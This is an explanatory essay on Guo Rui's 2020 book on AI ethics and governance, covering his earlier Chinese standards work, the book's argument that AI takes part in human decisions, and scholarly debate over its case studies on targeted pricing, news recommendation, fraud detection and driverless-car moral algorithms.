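# Guo Rui's "The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence" (人工智能的伦理和治理, 2020)

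## Guo Rui's work on AI standards before the book, 2018–2019

The Chinese legal scholar Guo Rui (郭锐) published *The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (人工智能的伦理和治理) with Law Press China in August 2020. AI ethics is the study of right and wrong in building and using AI, and the rules people draw from it. Governance means the laws, standards, company bodies and procedures a society uses to steer a technology. Before writing the book, Guo worked on both for China's national standards system, where he contributed to a January 2018 white paper and a May 2019 report on ethical risk.

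Guo earned his first two law degrees at China University of Political Science and Law, then a master's degree and a doctorate at Harvard Law School. He became an associate professor at Renmin University of China in Beijing, where he worked on company law, financial regulation and human rights and led a disability law clinic. *Rui Guo*, a Fairbank Center for Chinese Studies profile from his later stay at Harvard, describes the clinic as nationally influential. Future Forum's *The Youth Council (Honorary)* lists him as lead expert of the ethics research group within the national AI standards working group. He was a visiting scholar at the Fairbank Center and Harvard Law School in 2024–25, and the Harvard profile refers to his Renmin professorship in the past tense.

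A standards body brings companies, researchers and officials together to agree on definitions, data formats, test methods and minimum requirements for a product. These agreements let one firm's equipment work with another's and give buyers a way to judge quality. Chinese planners wanted AI standards to cover safety and ethics as well as data formats, which raised questions that lawyers routinely handle, such as fault, compensation, consent and trade secrets.

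### The white paper and its authors

The *Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper* (2018) is a plan for future standards and does not set any itself. The China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, compiled it under the guidance of the Standardization Administration of China. The preface gives a largely industrial motive, which is that China and the rest of the world were starting from roughly the same point in AI standards, so a country that moved quickly could take the lead.

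The Chinese original, 中国电子技术标准化研究院's *人工智能标准化白皮书（2018 版）* (2018), divides the planned standards into six groups. Five range from basic terminology to applications such as transport and medicine. The sixth, safety and ethics, applies to all the others. The drafters conceded that this group contained little beyond rules for particular fields, such as biometric identification and self-driving cars, and supporting standards on data security and privacy. They also expected ethical and safety standards to lag behind the technology and therefore provoke more disagreement.

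The white paper's section on safety, ethics and privacy takes up about three of the roughly sixty pages before the appendices. The evidence that Guo wrote it is his biography, which appears in Chinese and English in 民商法律网's *法学茶座|新书快递|《人工智能的伦理和治理》* (2020), a notice of the book on a Chinese civil-law website. According to the Chinese version, Guo helped to write the white paper and wrote its part on "safety, privacy and ethics". The English version mentions that he took part in the drafting, but not that he wrote a section. The notice first appeared on the WeChat account of Guo's own institute at Renmin, so it is not independent evidence.

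The white paper's list of contributors names 30 organisations and no individuals. The organisations include Renmin University, Tsinghua University, Huawei, Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba and the Chinese arms of IBM and Intel. In *Excerpts from China’s ‘White Paper on Artificial Intelligence Standardization’* (Ding, 2018), a partial English translation, the editors put the number at more than 30. Because so many organisations contributed, it is safer to treat the section as a joint text in which Guo had a leading part than as a statement of his personal views.

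### From safety to ethics

The section opens with trust. People must believe that AI will bring them far more safety than harm, the drafters argue, or the technology cannot develop at all. They then explain why that trust is hard to earn. An AI system, once running, makes decisions without further instructions from the person who started it, and it corrects itself as it goes. Its designers and manufacturers may therefore fail to foresee what it will do. (Guo's book later builds on a related trait, which he calls autonomy: AI's deep part in human decisions.)

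The drafters contrast AI with nuclear technology, which needs large installations that a state can find and control. They say AI needs only computers and the internet, so anyone with the skills can build a product anywhere, and it is hard to trace how the program runs or where it spreads. Because traditional controls do not work, they argue, regulators have to make sure that the technology itself and its uses meet ethical requirements. The goals that designers give a system must agree with the interests and morals of most people, so that it makes reasonably safe decisions even in new circumstances.

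This reasoning has a gap. If a regulator cannot find the people who build a dangerous system, it will find an ethical requirement no easier to enforce against them than a technical one. The drafters propose defining the rights and duties of the developer, the manufacturer or service provider, and the final user. That works for companies selling products under their own names, but it does much less about the anonymous builders who made the nuclear comparison alarming. For cases that cross borders, the drafters recommend that China promote a common set of international principles and standards.

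### Two principles

The ethical part of the section rests on two principles. The first is human interests, meaning that AI should have human benefit as its final goal. This principle covers respect for human rights, the greatest benefit to people and the natural environment, and the reduction of technical risks and social harm. The drafters want governments to educate the public about AI ethics and to keep society alert to abuse.

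The principle is so broad that it would exclude almost nothing, and its content comes mainly from one example. In the example, a university assesses applications using machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in past data and applies them to new cases. If the old admissions records reflect discrimination against women, deliberate or not, the program will learn to discriminate too. The drafters warn that repeated calculation may make the bias worse, creating a vicious circle that can persist in society permanently if nobody corrects it. They do not explain how this would happen, but the most likely mechanism is that each year's decisions join the records from which the program learns the next year, so a drop in the share of women admitted one year becomes evidence against women the next.

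The example is hypothetical, but it shows clearly how harm can occur even if nobody intends it and the machine works properly. It is also the closest the section comes to a rule of fairness, which is not listed as a separate principle.

The second principle is liability, and it has two parts. The part on developing the technology is based on transparency. People should know how and why an AI system reached a decision, because otherwise they cannot work out who is answerable for it. For neural networks, the layered programs behind most modern AI, this means knowing why a given input led to a given output. The drafters also ask for openness about data sources, since a data set that looks sound can contain hidden prejudice, and for attention to the hazards of several AI systems working together.

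This was a demanding standard for 2018. In the white paper's technical chapter, 中国电子技术标准化研究院 describes deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks, as having given up interpretability in pursuit of results. The ethics section therefore made liability depend on explanations that the leading technique of the time did not provide. The drafters also did not say who should bear the loss when no explanation is available, which is the case a court would find hardest.

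The main principle for using the technology is that rights and responsibilities should match. Companies should keep proper records of necessary commercial data, accept supervision of their algorithms and submit their applications to reasonable review. In return, they may continue to protect their core parameters through intellectual property and trade secrets. The drafters admitted that neither business nor government had fully put this principle into practice. They blamed engineers and design teams who overlook ethical questions, an industry not used to considering the needs of everyone a product affects, and a failure to balance secrecy against transparency. Several of the companies listed as contributors had an obvious stake in that balance, and the text does not say how to strike it.

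Outside readers have sometimes confused the two levels. *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, a study by MERICS, a German think tank on China, lists human interest, liability and the consistency of rights and responsibilities as three overarching considerations, but the Chinese text places the last of these under liability, alongside transparency. This placement means that the drafters saw openness and business duties mainly as ways of making somebody answerable. MERICS also reads the white paper as a sign that the Chinese government wanted to use technical standards to govern AI at home and abroad, which fits the preface and the call for international principles.

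### Why consent is not enough

The section's most developed legal argument is about privacy. The drafters describe existing rules as dividing the collection of personal information into two kinds, with and without the user's express consent. This division assumes that people who consent know roughly what they are giving away. AI undermines that assumption because a program can infer things that nobody disclosed. It can derive private facts from public data, and it can draw conclusions about a person's friends, relatives and colleagues from that person's online behaviour and relationships.

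Consent fails here in two ways. The user agreed to hand over certain data but could not have known what a program would later deduce from it, and the friend or colleague never agreed to anything. A longer consent form might help slightly with the first problem but not with the second.

The drafters see the problem in government as well as in companies. AI makes it easier for the government to collect and use citizens' data, which can improve public services, but they write that the risk of improper use by departments and individual officials deserves sufficient attention. This is fairly direct for a document prepared under official guidance, though it proposes no specific remedy against the state.

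General proposals follow instead. Law and standards should regulate the collection and use of data directly, whether or not the person has consented. Designers should have workable procedures, adapted to different uses, for protecting the people whose data is used. Rules should cover inferences that go beyond what someone originally agreed to reveal.

The last and most unusual proposal is an "algorithmic agent", a program that acts for a person in dealings over data. It would set different permissions for different situations and manage what the person agrees or refuses to share. For instance, it might give a person's location to a map service during a journey but withhold it from an advertiser. The drafters liked the idea because people could control their data while still allowing others to use it. The IEEE, an international engineering association, was pursuing a similar idea at the time.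 中国电子技术标准化研究院 lists a project for a standard on AI agents for personal data among the IEEE's ethics projects.

Such an agent could refuse requests that pass through it, but it couldn't stop a company from inferring things about the agent's owner from other people's records. The proposed limits on inference would have to prevent that, and the section gives no detail on how a regulator would detect a forbidden inference or prove that it occurred.

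### The remarks and the risk report of 2019

In January 2018, the same month as the white paper, the Standardization Administration approved a national group to coordinate AI standards, with power to set up teams on particular subjects. Guo led its work on ethics. His public remarks from the following year are plainly his own, and they go further than the white paper on what it means to hold a machine to an ethical rule.

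Guo's argument about AI ethics appeared in April 2019 in 信息化协同创新专委会's *智能+”更应重视安全挑战* (2019), an article on AI security from the WeChat account of a Chinese committee on digital innovation. Guo reasoned that law normally addresses those who can follow its principles, namely human beings and organisations that the law treats as persons. Under current technical conditions, an intelligent machine is not among them because it cannot make ethical decisions. But its decisions have ethical consequences, and AI simulates, extends and expands human intelligence, so Guo concluded that ethical principles should apply to AI systems.

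The conclusion makes more sense alongside his practical advice in the same article, which was to define rights and duties for developers, producers or service providers, and users. On this reading, the principles set a standard for what the system does, and these parties must ensure that it meets the standard. The principles can therefore serve a purpose even if the machine cannot follow them and is not a moral being.

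In the same article, Tian Haiping, a philosopher at Beijing Normal University, pointed to a weakness in this kind of scheme. So many parties are involved in an AI system, from the writers of the algorithm to the telecommunications provider, that after a traffic or medical accident it may be impossible to identify one responsible party. Tian therefore wanted a designated representative to settle who owes what. Guo's list sets out what each party should do beforehand, but it does not by itself show whose failure caused a particular crash. The white paper called for transparency so that this could be determined, but that depended on explanations that were often unavailable.

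Guo's wording is also some evidence about who wrote the white paper's ethics section. His advice on rights and duties names the same parties as that section's passage on liability, in nearly the same Chinese phrases. The match lends some support to the Chinese version of his biography, though he may have been repeating a document he knew well.

The article ended its discussion of ethics by citing unnamed experts, who recommended setting up a fairly uniform system for assessing AI's risks before the technology enters daily life on a large scale. They said the system should include concrete indicators that researchers and companies can use. In the earlier white paper, 中国电子技术标准化研究院 had also called for systems that directly affect human safety to be assessed before they came into wide use, and for research towards standards on safety risks, ethical design and safety evaluation.

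The report on ethical risk, 人工智能伦理风险研究 (roughly "Research on the Ethical Risks of AI"), came out in May 2019, according to 民商法律网, and Guo led the drafting. Ethical risk here means the chance that developing or using an AI system will harm people or violate their values. MERICS (2021) lists the report in a timeline as the "AI Ethical Risks Analysis Report" and names the national AI standards group as its publisher. IAPP's *Rui Guo*, a speaker profile from an association of privacy professionals, describes a report by Guo on the ethics of AI as commissioned by the national standards authority. It therefore had official standing, though a research report does not bind companies as a regulation would.

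Baidu and Tencent had also put forward their own ethical principles for AI, and in 2019 the Ministry of Science and Technology issued eight principles for "responsible AI", written by a separate expert group. MERICS considered these eight, rather than the documents from the standards system, the most official statement of China's approach to AI ethics up to that time.

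## The book's structure and its case that AI is ethically different

Guo's book came out fifteen months after the report on ethical risk. 读书网, a Chinese book site, lists it as a 212-page paperback in a Renmin University series on the future rule of law, priced at 58 yuan. This account is based on the publisher's description and the full table of contents, both available in Chinese and English. The description states the central claim in a few sentences. The headings show the order of topics, but not what Guo argues under each.

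After a preface and an introduction, the first chapter covers where AI's ethical problems come from. It starts with AI's technical features, turns to basic ethical principles and ends with typical problems. The principles may be those in the white paper, human interests and liability, but the chapter's headings do not name them. Each of the next seven chapters covers one application.

| Chapter | Main title | Application |
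|---|---|---|
| 2 | Privacy in the Shadow of Big Data | Targeted marketing |
| 3 | The Attentiveness and Betrayal of Algorithms | Recommendation systems |
| 4 | The Myth of Risk Control | Fraud detection and risk control in finance |
| 5 | The Dilemma of Machine Decision-Making | Self-driving cars |
| 6 | The Confusion of the Human–Machine Relation | Sex robots |
| 7 | The Siren Song in the Ear of Power | Public decisions, including policing |
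| 8 | A Beautiful New World of Rights | Courts |

Chapter 9 presents risk management as a new approach to AI ethics and governance, and a closing discussion covers alertness to risk, planning a response and the role of law. Chapter 7 appears to start on page 93, judging by a stray page number in 读书网's copy of the contents. If so, the chapters on public decisions, courts and risk management take up more than half the book, which would suit an author who trained as a lawyer and worked on standards.

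### Taking part in human decisions

According to the description, AI is unique among technologies because of its "autonomy" (自主性), meaning that it already takes a deep part in human decisions and so differs in kind from technology in the traditional sense of a tool. This is a more modest meaning than the usual one of a machine that acts on its own will. Both "autonomy" and "take part" are in quotation marks in the notice on 民商法律网, which suggests that neither is meant quite literally.

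In Guo's view, a program that reads a patient's records, names a likely disease and recommends a treatment raises ethical questions that a thermometer does not. A thermometer gives a reading, and the doctor decides what it means and what to do about it. The program has done some of the deciding, even if the doctor signs the prescription.

The description gives two reasons why AI comes to have this part in decisions, one of which is the nature of the technology. *Before Ethical Thoughts* (Xu, 2026) explains that a traditional algorithm applies a fixed model to its input, while a machine-learning program derives its model from data. A self-driving car, for example, may have learned from past journeys when to brake. Nobody wrote a rule for the exact scene in front of it, and the passenger has no time to approve its choice beforehand.

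The other reason is the role society gives a system when people use it. Xu describes car insurers whose programs estimate a driver's future risk from facts such as years of driving and past accidents, which directly affects the premium. The arithmetic could be quite simple, but the program has a part in the decision because the insurer has agreed to charge what it calculates. If staff treated the figure as one piece of background information, the program's part would be much smaller.

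The distinction matters because the two cases call for different remedies. Engineers may be able to redesign a car that brakes badly. An insurer that relies too heavily on a score can change its own procedure without changing the program, for instance by requiring an employee to make the decision and give reasons.

However, basing the argument on the part society gives AI in decisions makes it harder to maintain that AI differs in kind from earlier tools. Insurers set premiums from printed tables long before machine learning, and universities have long admitted students by examination score, so society gave those tools a part in decisions too. AI would then have to differ in how deep its part goes, and the description includes no measure of depth. Its part may well be deeper, since one program can judge millions of people and revise its own model as it does so, but that sounds like a large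 difference of degree rather than the claimed difference in kind.

According to the description, AI's part in decisions has led to both short-term and long-term ethical problems, but the description doesn't classify any problem as one or the other. The headings of the chapter on courts come closest to such a division, covering first the ethical problems of systems already in use, then whether algorithms will replace the administration of justice, and then the risks of future applications.

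The claim also fits Guo's 2019 position that ethical principles apply to machines even though machines cannot make ethical decisions. A program can take part in a decision about a person without understanding right and wrong.

Other scholars shared Guo's view that AI was no longer a mere tool. A year before the book, Xie, Chen and Yang (2019), in *如何认识人工智能的伦理冲突?*, a review of Chinese and foreign research, described AI as turning from a passive tool into an agent that acts for people, and called for a new ethical framework to match. Sun and colleagues (2025), in *人工智能伦理问题与治理对策综述研究*, a review by business scholars, also describe a shift from a simple tool to an agent able to decide for itself. The publisher says that no single discipline had covered the challenges AI poses, and credits Guo with an original contribution. Given the literature that Xie and colleagues had already reviewed, any originality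 is more likely to lie in how Guo combined law, ethics and risk management than in the claim that AI is more than a tool.

Luo and Li go further than Guo in *The Possibility of Responsibility Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which traces AI's moral standing from an instrument, to a partner that works with people, to something close to a moral subject. They argue that AI changes both how people perceive moral questions and how they behave, and they want an ethics of responsibility that no longer puts human beings alone at the centre. Guo's claim, as the publisher states it, doesn't depend on these arguments and would hold even if no machine ever came close to being a moral subject.

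### The order of the introduction

Guo's introduction has six headed parts. The first is "'Untimely' Ethics", or in the book's own English version, "The 'Anachronistic' AI Ethics". The Chinese phrase, 不合时宜, means out of keeping with the times. Guo puts it in quotation marks, so he may be reporting a complaint about ethics rather than making one. The second part is about a crisis of ethical knowledge, but it is unclear from the heading what the crisis is.

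The third part is titled "The Ultimate Dilemma of AI Ethics". It is unclear what Guo means by this, since the publisher's description does not mention a dilemma and no explanation by Guo has surfaced elsewhere. The closest clue is the title of an online lecture on the ethics and governance of AI, *The Remorse of King Midas* (Guo, 2021), which Guo gave for Hong Kong Baptist University ten months after the book was published. In the Greek myth, Midas gets his wish that everything he touches turn to gold, and then finds that he cannot eat. Writers on AI often use the story to illustrate a machine that does exactly what its owner asked, with terrible results. Guo may have had this dilemma in mind, but the lecture's title is too little evidence to tell.

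The fourth part is about the defects of "moral algorithms" (道德算法), programs meant to make a machine choose by ethical rules. A carmaker might, for example, program a vehicle to minimise expected injuries when it cannot avoid a crash. The carmaker would then have to decide whether a passenger's injury counts as much as a pedestrian's, put a number on each kind of harm, and trust the car's sensors to recognise who is in the road. Xie and colleagues treat moral algorithms as one of four main strands of research, alongside moral philosophy, design ethics and social ethics, so Guo was criticising an established line of work. His chapter on self-driving cars discusses moral algorithms again through the trolley problem, the standard puzzle about whom to save when someone must be harmed. The heading in the introduction does not list the defects he found.

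The next topic is risk management, which means finding, rating and reducing risks throughout a system's life. The last heading, "The Game We Cannot Leave", is obscure, but it could refer to the idea that people can't simply opt out of a society that runs on AI.

The book's sequence can be read as a move from a crisis of ethical knowledge, through a dilemma and the faults of programmed morality, to risk management, a method that organisations can follow without first agreeing on a complete moral theory. For example, a company can discover that its software rejects qualified women and correct it while philosophers still disagree about what fairness is. But somebody has to decide which outcomes count as harms and how serious each one is, so risk management would not let Guo avoid the crisis entirely.

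In an autumn 2025 interview with the Harvard Undergraduate Law Review, *Legal Challenges in the Age of AI and U.S.–China Relations*, Guo said that many ethical principles address specific issues and miss the bigger picture. He now favours judging particular disputes against a broader idea of human flourishing. He made these remarks five years after the book, so they are not a safe guide to what he wrote in it.

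### False problems

The first of two objections from Chinese scholars predates the book. In *人工智能法学研究的反智化批判*, an attack on fashionable legal writing about AI, Liu Yanhong (2019) argued that many legal scholars were confusing autonomy with automation. An automated machine repeats a process, while an autonomous one makes its own choices. Liu borrows a definition under which an intelligent entity should at least be able to communicate, know itself and the outside world, pursue goals and create.

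Liu, a law professor at Southeast University, criticizes scholars who built theories on the 2015 death of a worker at a Volkswagen plant in Germany, which newspapers called the first killing by a robot. Liu argues that the worker had set off the automatic routine of an ordinary machine, and that the case was no different in principle from other industrial accidents. Liu also criticizes scholars who discussed theft from cash machines as a problem of the AI age, since China's first cash machine dates from 1987.

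Liu also complains of "false problems". After Saudi Arabia gave citizenship to a talking robot named Sophia in 2017, legal scholars began to ask whether dismantling it would be murder. Liu regards the citizenship as a publicity stunt and the question as worthless. Liu also sees no worth in proposals to punish robots under criminal law, because deleting a machine's data or scrapping it is ordinary repair work and causes it no suffering. These examples reflect a dilemma for the whole field. Existing law can handle the limited AI that exists, but scholars who have in mind a future AI with a will of its own are legislating for something that may never arrive.

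Much of this does not apply to Guo, who placed the duties on people and companies and whose case does not depend on robots being citizens or criminals. His definition of autonomy also requires much less than Liu's. Recommendation systems and credit checks would fail Liu's test, but they can still take part in human decisions.

The cash machine is a harder case for Guo. It checks a card and a balance and then pays or refuses, a decision that a bank clerk used to make. By the social route, it therefore has some part in a human decision, but Guo would presumably not want to say that it differs in kind from earlier tools. He could sensibly reply that its part is shallow because it follows fixed rules that the bank wrote and can explain, but this reply still needs the missing measure of depth.

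Liu's discussion of courts is more useful to Guo. Liu describes court AI in 2019 as a convenience, comparable to a clerk's switch from handwriting to typing, but warns that developers can write their own prejudices or commercial interests into software that nobody outside can inspect. Liu accepts that algorithmic discrimination has already appeared in several fields and makes injustice much harder to remedy. Guo could argue, though this is an inference from his position, that such discrimination does harm because people let the software into their decisions. They would still disagree about whether old legal doctrines are enough to deal with it. Liu thinks they are, and that the main task is to apply them to new situations, for example by asking how technology changes a person's duty of care.

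Court software also did more than help with typing. In the Harvard Undergraduate Law Review interview, Guo recalled that Chinese "smart court" projects for online disputes dated from 2017 and 2018, and that a pilot by the e-commerce company Alibaba had processed more than 90% of small-claim disputes. A system that handles that share of disputes has a considerable part in deciding who gets their money back, whether or not it has a will of its own.

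### Technical defects before ethical ones

Xu, a doctoral student in philosophy at Wuhan University, approaches the subject from an engineering perspective and does not cite Guo. Xu complains that writers on AI ethics start from a bad outcome, blame a lack of ethical care, and demand that somebody repair the algorithm. Xu argues that some of these outcomes follow from "innate technical defects" that ethical care could not have removed.

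Xu lists three defects of machine learning. It depends on the quantity, quality and distribution of its data, so a car trained only on motorways will perform badly in a city. It is biased by design, because a program has to give some features more weight than others before it can predict anything. And it is often a black box, meaning that even people who have the code can't explain its results. Xu regards these defects as "pre-ethical" and neutral in value, and argues that people can soften their consequences but should stop demanding that ethics cure them.

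The argument is useful against careless demands for "unbiased" AI, but it proves less than Xu wants. A model's need to prefer some features to others does not make unfair treatment of women unavoidable. In Xu's own car example, the makers could have chosen different training data. Trade secrecy, one of the listed causes of the black box, is a company's decision rather than a property of neural networks. Xu also mentions researchers who build models that people can interpret from the start, which is a technical remedy for a supposedly innate defect.

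Guo's position allows a further reply, though this is again an inference. A flaw in a program may be purely technical while no one uses the program. Once an insurer or a court acts on the output, someone has chosen to expose other people to the flaw, and that choice can be judged ethically. Xu comes close to granting this, writing that algorithms either assist or replace human decisions and that the social problems arising from their use do have an ethical character. The objection therefore weakens the technical route in Guo's claim more than the social one.

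The two make fairly similar practical recommendations. Xu favours "envelopment", an idea from the philosopher Scott Robbins. It restricts where a system operates, what inputs it receives and what outputs it may produce, so that its results stay acceptable even if its workings remain obscure. Risk management could include envelopment as one of its measures.

By 2026, AI agents carry out long tasks themselves. They fit Guo's claim, and "taking part" may even understate what they do, since a user can set a goal and leave every later choice to the program. In the Harvard Undergraduate Law Review interview, Guo said that decisions now come out of "hybrid human–machine processes" that leave gaps in responsibility. One of his examples was Amazon's dispute over Comet, a shopping agent from Perplexity. Vaughn reports in *The 9th Circuit’s Browser Analogy Leaves a Liability Vacuum* that a US appeals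 court lifted an order against Comet on 4 August 2026. According to JOLT Digest, the judges treated the agent as an extension of its user, so in law the user had accessed Amazon. On that narrow question, at least, the court relied on something close to the old idea of a tool.

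## The seven case studies

Guo's seven cases range from shopping to the courts. The contents list on 民商法律网 gives three or four headings for each. The selection is fairly conventional. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* sorts the problems of AI as a tool into privacy, manipulation, opacity, bias, human-robot interaction, employment and the effects of autonomy. Of these, only employment has no obvious place among Guo's cases.

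### Targeted marketing

Companies that target their marketing use records of what people buy, read and search for to predict what each person will buy next. *Algorithmic Recommendations Can Finally Be Turned Off*, a 2022 Chinese article translated by the American think tank CSIS, explains that an internet company generally holds thousands or tens of thousands of facts about an ordinary user. Most come from other platforms, phone makers and telecoms operators. Engineers then derive new facts from these. For example, they might use a person's phone model and shopping list to assign the label "considerable buying power".

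A seller can use such a label to set prices as well as choose advertisements. Guo's chapter covers a practice that Chinese shoppers call 大数据杀熟, roughly "using big data to fleece regulars". For example, a hotel site might offer a room for 300 yuan to a newcomer who is comparing several sites, and for 340 yuan to a customer who always books there. The regular pays more because the site infers from the data that he or she won't look elsewhere. Each customer sees only one price, so the regular may never find out.

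Guo discusses this under privacy, although overcharging may seem to belong under consumer law. Wen Shiyang and Zhu Haoyu (2025) give a good reason for his choice in *从消费者权到个人信息保护*. The practice depends on personal data, so control over the data can prevent it, whereas consumer law has clear limits in dealing with it. In *算法个性化定价规制的逻辑转换*, Wang Xiaoye (2026) sets out economists' partial defence of such pricing, which is that different prices can bring in buyers whom a single price would exclude, and so raise total welfare. Wang replies that the seller is using its information advantage to take the gap between what customers pay and what they would have been willing to pay. Both points can be true, since a new customer may really get a cheaper room at a regular customer's expense.

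Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, forbids unreasonable differences in treatment of this kind. Wen and Zhu found that consumers very rarely win cases under it, and that some sellers now exclude regular customers from promotions instead of raising their prices. In January 2026 the market regulator opened an antitrust investigation into the travel company Ctrip. According to Wang Xiaoye, the investigation mainly concerns Ctrip's interference in merchants' pricing but also touches on the fleecing of regular customers.

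The chapter then turns to the spread of the "panopticon", a prison that the philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed in the eighteenth century. (The book's English contents list wrongly attributes it to Hume.) Its cells surround a central tower, and the prisoners can't tell whether a guard is watching, so they have to behave as if one always is. Lu Yufeng's *信息社会中的技术反噬效应及其法治挑战* uses the same image for one effect of misused information technology. The comparison fits marketing imperfectly, because Bentham's design works only if the prisoners know about the tower, and many shoppers have little idea who is watching them. It fits better when people avoid certain searches because they expect somebody to keep a record.

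Guo's last heading links the right to privacy with moral agency, the capacity to make choices and answer for them. He may have meant that people who expect to be watched constantly act to satisfy the observer and get less practice in judging for themselves. If so, privacy would matter even to someone no company ever overcharged.

### News recommendation

The next chapter uses Toutiao, ByteDance's news app, as its example. A recommendation system estimates how likely a user is to open, like or finish each item, then shows the most promising items first. The CSIS translation compares this to guessing the next roll of a die that has landed on six twenty times in a row. Most people would bet on another six, and the program likewise predicts that readers will want more of what they have already read.

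In a simple model, each fact about the user has a weight, and an engineer can see which facts mattered most. Deep learning predicts better but is often a black box, so the company may not be able to explain why a reader received a particular story.

Guo's chapter title refers to the "attentiveness and betrayal" of algorithms. The betrayal may be what the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called an "information cocoon", in which people choose the information that pleases them until they rarely meet a different view. Recommendation algorithms could strengthen this effect by choosing for them. Kuang, in *Logic, Ethics and Regulation of Intelligent Recommendation Algorithme Technology*, argues that algorithms now filter and define information, and have in a sense taken over the value judgements that traditional media used to make.

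The chapter ends with the diversity of society, which differs from the variety in one person's feed. If a million readers each had a narrow feed, all on different subjects, society would remain diverse, but people would have read less in common and would be less likely to run into disagreement. The opposite could happen if a program pushed the same popular items to everyone. A regulator would need different measurements to detect these two outcomes, and it is unclear from Guo's heading which of them worried him.

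Since 1 March 2022, Article 17 of China's recommendation rules has required providers to offer either an option that ignores personal characteristics or a convenient way to switch recommendations off. But the writer in CSIS's translation, an IT professional, took some time to find the switch in several major apps, and suggested requiring express permission before personalisation starts. Requiring permission might not change much either. Xu Ke and Cheng Hua (2022), in *算法悖论与制度因应*, surveyed Chinese users and found that people's worries about algorithms often did not match their behaviour, and that they traded those worries off against convenience.

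The courts have also considered what a recommender is answerable for, though on a narrower question than diversity. In China's first algorithm recommendation case, according to a legal article translated by CSIS, the video company iQIYI sued ByteDance because Toutiao had recommended users' clips of a hit television drama. iQIYI argued that ByteDance knew, or should have known, that the clips infringed its rights.

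### Fraud detection and financial risk

Banks and payment companies train programs on past transactions to spot fraud. The program scores each new payment on details such as its size, place and time, and the bank blocks or checks those above a chosen score. Guo's first heading in this chapter concerns the predicament of AI in fighting fraud. He may have had several difficulties in mind, but one follows from arithmetic alone.

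The figures in this example are invented and do not come from the book. Suppose that 1,000 of 1,000,000 payments are fraudulent, and that a detector catches 99% of the frauds but flags 1% of the honest payments.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Honest | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,980 | 989,020 | 1,000,000 |

The detector raises 10,980 alarms, of which 990, or about 9%, are correct. The rest flag customers who have done nothing wrong, even though the product could fairly be called "99% accurate". Honest payments outnumber frauds by 999 to one, so even a small error rate among them produces many false alarms. To make about half the alarms correct, the bank would have to cut the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% without missing any more fraud.

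The detector is still useful, because checking 10,980 payments is far easier than checking a million. The harm depends on what the bank does next. Confirming a payment by text message takes the customer a few seconds, but a frozen account could leave an innocent person unable to pay the rent.

Guo's next case is "overconfident" AI risk control, seen from a macro perspective. This could refer to a familiar problem in financial regulation. A lender's model learns from past borrowers, so it may fail when the economy changes, and if many lenders rely on similar models, they will all make the same mistake at once. No lender can see that danger by testing its own model. Guo Li and Shang Bowen (2023) make a related point about financial technology in general in *应对“科林格里奇困境”*. They argue that advance assessments do not reliably predict its risks and social consequences, and that legislation struggles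 to keep up with it.

The last heading contrasts what technology cannot do with what society can. In the fraud example, society's response could include a quick appeal, a human reviewer and compensation for people whose accounts the bank froze by mistake. None of these requires a better fraud detector.

### Driverless cars

A driverless car uses cameras and other sensors to identify nearby people and objects, predicts how they will move, and steers and brakes accordingly. Guo outlines the technology, then moves to the trolley problem. In Philippa Foot's original version, the driver of a tram that cannot stop must either let it kill five people on the track or turn it onto another track, where it will kill one. Judith Jarvis Thomson later asked about a bystander who could save the five by pushing a large man off a bridge into the tram's path. Many more people object to pushing the man than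 to turning the tram, although each saves five people and kills one.

Xu Yingjin (2023), in *人工智能必须考虑风土性因素*, collects evidence on how people respond to trolley problems. In one American experiment, 133 of 147 participants turned the tram to save five people, but only about a third would do so if the one person killed instead was a relative. The Moral Machine, an online survey by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gathered some 40 million decisions about unavoidable crashes from 233 countries and territories. Respondents in an "Eastern" group that included China and Japan gave less weight to the number of victims and more to whether the victims were obeying traffic law. "Western" respondents were more inclined to let the car continue, and a "Southern" group more often spared women.

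Such results record what people choose on a screen, which does not prove what a car ought to be programmed to do. They also suggest that no single rule would satisfy every country. Guo's introduction had already raised the "defects" of moral algorithms. Xu Yingjin (2022) gives one reason for such doubts in *边沁、罗尔斯与分配正义的算法化研究*, where he argues that neither utilitarianism, nor John Rawls's theory of justice, nor virtue ethics can be turned into an algorithm for distributing social resources.

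The sharpest Chinese dispute over moral algorithms for self-driving cars came after Guo's book. Li Dashan (2023), in *自动驾驶无需高阶道德算法*, separates "first-order" moral algorithms, such as stopping at red lights and giving way to ambulances, from "high-order" ones that apply a theory such as utilitarianism. Li thinks a car needs first-order algorithms to drive expertly, but that high-order ones are neither necessary nor feasible. He thinks engineers should instead improve sensors, chips and software so that dilemmas rarely arise.

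Luo Yuzhong and Mei Qijun (2026) replied in *自动驾驶无需高阶道德算法吗？*, which repeats Li's title as a question. They see Li's first-order algorithms as ordinary legal and commercial requirements, so they think the real dispute is about crashes a car can't avoid. Better equipment will make these rarer but won't end them, because brakes fail, pedestrians behave unpredictably and a lorry can lose control in the oncoming lane. If the makers give the car no instructions for such a case, they have still made a decision in advance. Luo and Mei also think people forgive a panicking human for acting at random but expect more from a machine.

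They want the government to set one standard for all cars. If buyers could choose, each would have a reason to pick a car that put its own passengers first, and the roads could become more dangerous for everyone. Luo and Mei propose four principles, each of which gives way to those before it:

1. Everyone has an equal right to life.
2. People who obey traffic law have priority over people who break it.
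3. The car should cause the least harm.
4. If the harm is equal, the car should keep to its course.

Luo and Mei accept a severe consequence of this order. A car forced to choose between hitting a larger group of people breaking traffic law and a smaller group obeying it should hit the larger group. They defend this as fair to those who are not at fault and as an incentive to obey the law. Many people would think crossing on a red light should not count so heavily against someone's life, and the four principles give them no reason to change their minds. The ranking would keep a program from getting stuck between competing values, and *自动驾驶价值敏感设计与伦理原则排序的实现机制* (2026) also argues for ranked principles on this ground. But people would still disagree over what the ranking should be. For instance, Sui and Sunday Grève (2024), in *A Confucian Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, would base the program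 on Confucian ethics.

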